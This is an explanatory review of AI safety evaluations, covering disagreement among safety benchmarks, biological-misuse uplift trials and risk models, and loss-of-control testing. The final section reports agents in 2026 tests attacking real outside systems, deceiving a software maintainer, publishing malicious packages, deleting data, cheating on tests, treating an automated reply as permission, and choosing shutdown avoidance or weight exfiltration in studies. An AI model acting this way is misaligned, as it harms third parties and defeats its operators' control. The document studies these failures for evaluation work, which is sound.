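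Safety tests with the same label don't necessarily support each other. Desai and colleagues compared 48 benchmarks, after dropping eight of the original 56 because of saturation or inconsistent formatting. Capability tests with the same label ranked the models fairly consistently, but safety tests often didn't. Among tests of refusal, of bias and of recognising unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Some safety tests correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other.

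The way answers are graded may partly explain the weak agreement. When the researchers divided the benchmarks by whether another AI model graded the answers, benchmarks that shared a grading method tended to agree, and sharing a label no longer made a detectable difference. They caution that weak agreement doesn't mean the benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" and "refusal" may each cover several different things. That is fair to the people who built the tests, but a buyer who reads one "bias" score still can't assume that another test would have given a similar one.

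Desai and colleagues used only single-turn questions. Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among tests of AI agents, which they ran on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm. But on R-Judge, where models have to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, it correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's safety score depends on how little of each harmful task an agent completes, whether or not it refused, so a model that tries and fails can look safe.

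R-Judge's main score, F1, has a different weakness, which is that a program can outscore some models by answering "unsafe" every time. F1 combines the share of a model's warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe records that it catches. Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the set, so this program would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

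Small samples can also produce misleading patterns. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. They add that the benchmarks test different behaviour, so disagreement between them doesn't invalidate any of them.

Even a single benchmark can measure several things at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined a public safety leaderboard with 81 models. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, leaving little difference between models. The paper therefore analysed 398 items from the fourth, HarmBench.

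Three numbers for each model predicted which HarmBench items it passes clearly better than one number did, which suggests that HarmBench measures more than one tendency. The three numbers were for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. Copyright was the most distinct, probably because a model can only reproduce a text it has memorised. But separating direct from embedded requests improved the predictions even without the copyright items.

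This affects comparisons between companies. Among models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse, those from OpenAI and Anthropic still differed on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each of the three types, they differed on only one item. Some of the apparent difference may therefore have come from averaging the three types together, though the researchers can't rule out that part of it is real.

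### What imperfect tests are good for

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all this and still argue that an imperfect test detects change and ranks models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and concluded that scores "remain useful evidence" if people interpret them carefully. Stewart and colleagues also accept that a combined score can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. However, such a ranking can show only that one model is safer than another, not whether either will cause harm.

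A test result can support a claim about change. If a new model solves many more hacking puzzles than the last one under the same conditions, its developer has good reason to look more closely, even if nobody knows what the puzzles imply about crime. But the puzzles must be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Both models also need a generous testing budget, or the newer one's advantage may not appear.

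It also works for ranking models on the behaviour the test measures. An evaluator who can study only three of ten models in depth could reasonably pick the three with the highest scores. The ranking may not hold for "safety" in general, as Llama-3.1-8B's results show.

A single verified success is enough to show that a model *can* do something. None of these uses gives an official grounds to declare that a model can't cause a particular harm, or that the risk is below a legal limit. Both claims need the premises of the inability argument. To show that expected harm is below a limit, the official also needs an estimate of how often people would try to cause the harm and how much damage they would do.

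### Matching a test to a scenario

Gekker and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and working towards the test. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow a model's release and worries about software developers who already work at infrastructure sites. These developers can program and know the site, so testing the model's general programming or its ability to research a target from outside would waste effort. But they may not be able to move from one computer to another inside the network. The danger threshold could then be malicious code that does this without being detected by standard security products.

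They add that a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and closely connected to the threat, and that experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. It's much better to argue about where to put the threshold before anyone has seen the results.

With the lessons from the other studies added, the checklist looks like this:

1. Decision: who will use the result, and what would they do differently after a pass and after a fail?
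2. Attacker: what can this person or AI system already do, and with how much money and time?
3. Step: is the tested ability something the attacker lacks, and is there a way around it?
4. Task: is it easy enough for a failure to be reassuring, or realistic enough for a success to be alarming? Could the model have seen the answers?
5. Threshold: did the evaluators set it in advance, using the scores of real people?
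6. Effort: did they try at least as hard as the attacker would, and was the score still rising when they stopped?
7. Scoring: how large is the margin of error, and what would a program that always gives the same answer score?
8. Expiry: which new tools, changes to the model or leaks of its weights would make the result out of date?

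## Biological misuse, from written exams to laboratory trials

Evaluators have used almost every kind of test on one severe scenario, in which a few people with little training make a virus and start an epidemic. They would have to learn what to do, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, fix what goes wrong, and release the virus before anyone caught them, and each kind of test covers only part of this process.

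| Kind of test | Step it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge exam | Finding and understanding published science | Using that science |
| Troubleshooting exam | Working out why an experiment failed | Doing the experiment |
| Agent task | Design and analysis on a computer | Anything physical |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Hands-on production | Obtaining materials, avoiding the police, release |
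| Planning and acquisition study | Obtaining materials, avoiding detection, planning the release | Whether the plan would work |

### What each kind of test involves

Knowledge exams are the easiest tests to run and the least informative about attackers. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the tests of eight AI companies. It compares the questions in one common exam to a science quiz. In another exam, models must find errors that its makers added to published laboratory instructions, although an attacker could look up the correct version.

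The *Virology Capabilities Test* comes closer to laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built it from 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and intended the answers to be impossible to find online. For each question, the person or model must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, so a random guess succeeds at most about one time in 16. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of them.

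Even this exam tests only knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material and don't measure whether anyone could carry out an attack from start to finish. Its published scores also exclude the questions with images, which make up 172 of the 279 in its version of the exam. People troubleshooting a failed experiment often have to judge from what they see, so a text-only score omits an important part of that skill.

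Agent tasks are longer jobs that a model does with software tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests whether language models can operate specialised programs for designing proteins, though it gives them more structure than an attacker would have. Some developers withhold some information about their biological AI tools to prevent misuse, and the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent can reconstruct a tool from what is public. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), agents have already beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at writing instructions for laboratory robots.

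Some studies test planning and acquisition, the non-scientific parts of an attack. In an early one, summarised in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), the RAND Corporation randomly assigned teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, then had the plans scored. The 45 participants varied in their knowledge of biology and AI. Teams with a model didn't score significantly higher.

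In *Sandpaper Socks*, Shoemaker (2025) explains why this work needs terrorism experts as well as biologists. A group might choose a less lethal weapon because it is easier to hide from the authorities. An evaluator who looked only at the science could spend a whole budget testing whether an AI model helps with a weapon the group would never choose. Shoemaker's company, Frontier Design, puts scientific and operational experts on the same team so that these trade-offs come up during the exercise.

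### The exam result that forecasters expected after 2030

The Virology Capabilities Test is unusual because experts have estimated what a high score would mean for the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI models gained certain abilities.

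The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected a model to match that team only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

These forecasts don't show that the risk had already risen fivefold, because the experts weren't estimating the effect of the exam score alone. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s may think that a model which achieves it early must be good at many other things too, and may raise the forecast partly for that reason. In the institute's next survey, which began after o3's result, participants started from a median of 0.3%, not 1.5%, which gives some reason to doubt the larger figure. They were a different group and the definition of the epidemic was slightly wider, so the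 difference doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent.

### Novices at a desk

An exam score says nothing about whether a beginner could make use of the model's knowledge, so evaluators run uplift studies. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people without AI, AI without people, and the two together. Their main measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

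*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made all three comparisons on eight sets of written and computer tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

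The models often did better alone than with a novice. Novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of the gap comes from comparing different models, but the study also found that its novices weren't getting the best available help. Safeguards weren't much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

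The sample was small. Ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with programming experience did the computer tasks, usually one each. The ratio of 4.16 is therefore good evidence that models help beginners answer hard questions, but a poor guide to how much they would help another group.

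### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., February 2026) reports the largest trial of physical laboratory work so far. Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

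The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Organisers set the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off.

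Four people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). People with models did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

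Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The researchers devised this analysis after the planned comparison proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned result, although several versions of the calculation gave similar answers.

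The trial was also too small for the success rates it found. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Because "no significant difference" may only mean that a study was too small, they also recommend *equivalence tests*, which check whether an effect lies within limits that the researchers set beforehand.

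A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval for the difference between the groups that runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to about 7 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against the rise of more than 20 points that its designers had expected, but it can't rule out a rise of 5 points.

A difference in percentage points is often more useful here than the ratio U. If a model raises success from 0.1% to 0.5%, U is 5. If it raises success from 50% to 70%, U is only 1.4, yet the second model adds 50 times as many capable people. When nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But with groups of about 75, a single lucky participant could make the ratio infinite.

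### How the trial changed forecasts of an epidemic

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, but they also greatly overestimated how much the models would help.

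After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. The drop is modest for a result that surprised most of the people who saw it, but it is about as large as it could sensibly be, because an estimate of 0.3% can't fall by more than 0.3 points.

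The forecasters said they would change their estimates more if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, found worse results. If 25% of the model group and still only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If 50% of the model group succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would thus only about double the estimated risk, compared with a repeat that found no such advantage. This is plausible, because the definition of the outbreak includes laboratory accidents and because skilled attackers don't need the help a novice does.

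The forecasters expected 7% success with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their record suggests these figures could be too low or too high. Experts in the first survey expected models to take years longer to pass the virology exam than they did, while those in the second expected models to be much more useful in the laboratory than they were. They may have underestimated what models would know and overestimated beginners' ability to use it.

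### Why the exam and the trial gave different results

The most familiar explanation is *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people find hard to put into words. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes laboratory biology as an apprenticeship, more like plumbing or surgery than like other sciences. She argues that instructions have been published for decades, but people lack the feel for materials that comes from failing repeatedly beside an experienced colleague. A model can't supply that feel, even if it has read every paper. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits her account, because videos can show movements that text can't convey.

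Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. Beginners can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure may take years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, but most of those people then failed at other tasks.

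Some participants failed at planning rather than manual work. In the DNA task, they first had to work out at a desk which materials to combine. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones, yet only 12 finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four had used a wrong method. Many had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones.

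That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench. Of these, 12 did, or 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well participants in general would do at the bench, because people who choose the right materials are perhaps also more careful there. Still, wrong advice was a large part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

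Exams also differ from novice use because experts write the questions. A question in the Virology Capabilities Test already contains the relevant details in the right technical language, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter or how to tell a good answer from a bad one. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped them troubleshoot. But those who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

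If the novices were held back by a lack of manual skill, better advice from newer models will help only slowly, but if they were held back by wrong advice, the trial's result may already be out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. This is a reason to expect more uplift, but they reanalysed old transcripts and didn't test newer models with new volunteers. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

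Automation might also make physical skill less of a barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. The laboratory's published demonstrations don't show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

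The exam shows that a model can give expert-level answers to well-posed questions, so officials can no longer rely on gaps in its knowledge as a safeguard. The laboratory trial shows that, in summer 2025, such answers didn't enable many more beginners to finish the core tasks in eight weeks. It doesn't show whether the same is true for trained biologists, later models or people who have a year to work. It also didn't test a whole attack, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

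### Converting a trial result into a yearly risk

Suppose a future trial did find a large effect. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a way to estimate how much that would matter. He considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, so his figures exclude states, larger organisations and other weapons. His risk model has six factors:

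1. how many people there are with a given level of education
2. what share of them could make the virus
3. what share of those the authorities would catch or stop
4. what share would try in a given year
5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
6. how many people would die if it did

He then assumes that there are no safeguards and that AI crosses two thresholds. The first is enabling an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates in a trial to make an influenza virus. The second is helping to produce attack plans that expert judges in a study rate as satisfactory.

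The second factor changes most. Righetti raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make the virus from 1% to 11%, and the share of biology PhDs from 20% to 40%. His model includes about 20 million such graduates and only 150,000 PhDs, so the graduates affect the total far more. He also assumes that graduates and less educated people would be twice as likely to try. He does not change the chance of getting caught, the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic, or the number of deaths.

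Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and made their own estimates, with the median rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year in Righetti's estimates and from 2,000 to 8,000 in the reviewers'. He values the harm from his estimated increase at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

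The ranges are very wide. Righetti's 90% interval for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the reviewers' from 0.1% to 3.3%. The reviewers' agreement on the middle of the range also offers limited reassurance, because they were reviewing his report and used his six factors. If he missed an important obstacle, they may all have missed it too.

A laboratory trial gives direct evidence about only one factor, the share of people who could make the virus. Even that evidence depends on assuming that a few dozen volunteers in one city resemble 20 million graduates. The share who would try is the least reliable number, because it is below one person in a million in every group and no volunteer study can measure it. If the true share is a tenth of his estimate in every group, the risk is also a tenth of his estimate.

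The 2025 trial fell well short of his first threshold. Its tasks were simpler than making influenza, and the upper end of the interval for the difference between the groups was about 7 points, below the 10 he assumes. His 1.0% is an estimate for a model that may not exist yet, so quoting it as the current risk would be a mistake.

### Harder tests, and precautions before proof

Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that existing tests didn't provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs develop biological weapons. They wrote that models were nearing perfect scores on most public exams, that companies published too little about their private tests for outsiders to interpret the results, and that hardly any tests covered physical skill or access to a laboratory.

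One of their examples is Anthropic's trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The company treated a fivefold improvement as the threshold for significant additional risk, but people without AI had already scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, so either the scale went above 100% or nobody could have reached the threshold. The published description didn't make clear which. Four of the eight companies had apparently published nothing about biological tests.

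All this supports using harder tests, but they are scarce, more because of the time and staff they require than the money. In its lessons from the trial, METR (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark. But four people worked on the trial for over a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. A developer with a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it can't wait for a study like that.

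METR proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check how well the quick exams predict trial results. If a trial found that novices with a new model succeeded 15 percentage points more often, evaluators could look back at which exam scores had risen beforehand. Some trials would need to test teams of trained biologists, who are probably closer to being dangerous than beginners are. These trials would be much harder to run, because trained biologists are difficult to recruit and success at designing something new is difficult to define.

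Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to adopt stronger safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, despite the weak evidence. The company said at the time that it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. Low exam scores would have been reassuring, but the scores were high, so the danger remained plausible, and no better test was available. Sceptics can fairly object that companies shouldn't restrict their models on evidence this weak, because classifiers that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate scientists.

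A rough calculation supports them. If an official thinks there is only a 5% chance that a new model crosses both of Righetti's thresholds, releasing it without safeguards would add about 300 expected deaths a year, because the reviewers' figures imply about 6,000 for a model that does cross both. That could justify considerable inconvenience, even if the true figure is several times smaller.

The 2025 survey suggests that safeguards could prevent much of the added risk, though its estimates are expert opinions about hypothetical scenarios. Experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, compared with their original estimate of 0.3%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to get around their refusals, and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA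 to screen customers and orders.

METR argues that companies should build such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because development takes months and early use reveals which legitimate requests the classifiers block. A company can then release a model, wait for the next trial and tighten the safeguards if the result is bad. This doesn't work for models with published weights, so the trial would have to come before release.

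## Loss of control and what AI agents do without being asked

Loss of control can cause harm that nobody intends, whereas the biological scenario needs a person who wants to start an epidemic. In a loss-of-control scenario, an *AI agent*, a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, acts against its operators' intentions, and they can't readily stop it. For that to happen, the agent needs the *ability* to do the damage, a *propensity* to try, and an *opportunity*, such as an unmonitored internet connection.

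### Ability, propensity and opportunity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has separate tests of whether agents can copy themselves to other computers and whether they can break out of a *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment in which evaluators run them. Agents' lack of hacking ability is becoming less of a protection. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, though no human defenders were watching it.

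To assess propensity, AISI tests whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. Describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do takes much less work. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers lack construct validity as evidence about agents. In the paper's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will retire it tomorrow, and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at that company would get the same news in one email among others about lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out that the email mattered, and it could act in many ways instead of choosing yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question still open.

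Tests of opportunity examine the safeguards around the model. Evaluators check whether the sandbox contains the agent, whether monitoring software detects a forbidden action, and whether anyone can stop the agent in time. A team at AISI tries to get past the monitors that AI companies use internally.

The three factors multiply, as the steps of a cyberattack do. Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a year, and the agent tries something seriously harmful in one run in 10,000. One try in ten would succeed without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 95% of those. The company can expect one serious event every two years. If a new model succeeds at every try and nothing else changes, it can expect five events a year. Better hacking skills can't raise the number further, so the estimate then depends only on how often the agent tries and how often the safeguards fail.

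### What a clean record can rule out

Evaluators can measure a common behaviour with a few dozen runs, but most tests will never show a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

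p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is therefore one in a thousand. Even a behaviour that really occurs once in a thousand runs has a 5% chance of staying hidden throughout such a test, and one that occurs once in 3,000 runs has a 37% chance. At that second rate, three million runs in real use would produce about 1,000 incidents. To bring the bound down to one in a million, evaluators would need three million clean runs.

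The formula also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. Running ten scenarios 300 times each gives 3,000 runs and a lot of evidence about those ten scenarios, but very little about any others.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast rare behaviors from a small test. A single answer from a model is either harmful or harmless, but each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which testers can estimate by running the prompt many times. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually include some with even higher ones.

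The forecast relies on this increase being regular. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then among the worst prompts

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of producing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 100 chance. In base 10, −log Q has halved from 4 to 2. Another tenfold increase halves it to 1, so the forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 is a one in ten chance. For the worst in 100,000, it is about one in three.

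Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, first tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of the ten worst.

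They also tested misaligned choices by writing 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asking it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. They then took small samples in which no instructions had led the model to choose the misaligned option, and predicted how often it would do so across the full set. The forecasts were off by a factor of 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. An error of 11 times is large, but finding no misaligned choices in a small sample would not have given any estimate on its own.

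These results depend on prompts in real use coming from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal would break this assumption, as would customers who find new uses for a model. The largest forecast covered a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but companies may need forecasts that cover a million times as many or more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection also applies to the misaligned choices, because they were answers to multiple-choice questions.

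Tests of agents also take a long time to repeat. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work. Running 1,000 such scenarios 100 times each would take at least a million hours.

### Unrequested actions during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents being tested at several organisations attacked real targets without being asked to. The most useful figures come from AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers an accident in its own testing. AISI had run a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times across seven models. The agents had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI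 found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 10% to 35% for Mythos 5 and under 1% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions, but they shared 44 runs, about nine each, and nine runs without such an action leave an upper bound of 28% on a model's rate. The runs weren't entirely independent, because one agent left accounts and material online that later agents found and used.

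AISI says it hadn't anticipated actions of this extent and severity. It had some warning, because four days before the first of them it reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. That showed that models break the rules of a test, but not that they would target people outside it.

The design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. A fault in some runs made the challenge look impossible to solve within its scope, though agents also went outside the scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the task listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but did not explain what they could use the internet for. The software developer Simon Willison describes the episode as AISI accidentally attacking other organisations, which places responsibility on the people who ran the test. That seems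 fair, but it is common for operators to forget to rule something out, so the result is also relevant to ordinary use.

Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts. Evaluations of hacking skill aren't designed to estimate whether agents will stay inside the test environment, and in this case the intrusion was the first clear evidence of the agents' propensity to break out.

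Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records. An internal research model got into an outside system, and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

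Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within its scope. It had already seen milder forms of the two faults it identified: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it ought to stop. But the tests had not shown how serious this behaviour could become.

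Anthropic also had a chance to reduce the problem before release. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs and too small to act on. Employees found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

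All these attacks happened during evaluations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says a second testing organisation reported further cases on the same day as AISI. Evaluators therefore have to take into account the harm a test might do. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. It had previously relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Agents had acted against their operators' intentions, but the operators could still stop them, so this was only part of a loss-of-control scenario.

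### Repeating the incidents in simulation

The safer way to test propensity is to simulate the outside world as well. AISI did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, again with the misuse filters off. Help Net Security reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the task's scope in 29.2% of its runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other software successfully.

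A model has to be able to complete an attack as well as willing to start one, so some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect better hacking skills. Ability probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than its predecessors. But it often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

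By contrast, in OpenAI's own simulation, built from more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take actions such as unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and office settings.

Both sets of results could be correct. GPT-6 Astra may behave better on ordinary work but worse in a hacking exercise that gives it an incentive to leave the permitted area. The overall risk then depends on how often real users create such situations, which neither test measures. Suppose they make up one task in 10,000. Without safeguards, a 29.2% rate would add about 29 completed attacks per million tasks, while a 6.3% rate would add about six. A company could therefore halve all other misbehaviour and still have more of the most serious kind.

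Anthropic rebuilt the situation Mythos 5 had been in and tested its models in it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Another AI system was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour during the test, and Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions arise elsewhere, so these percentages aren't estimates of how the models behave in use.

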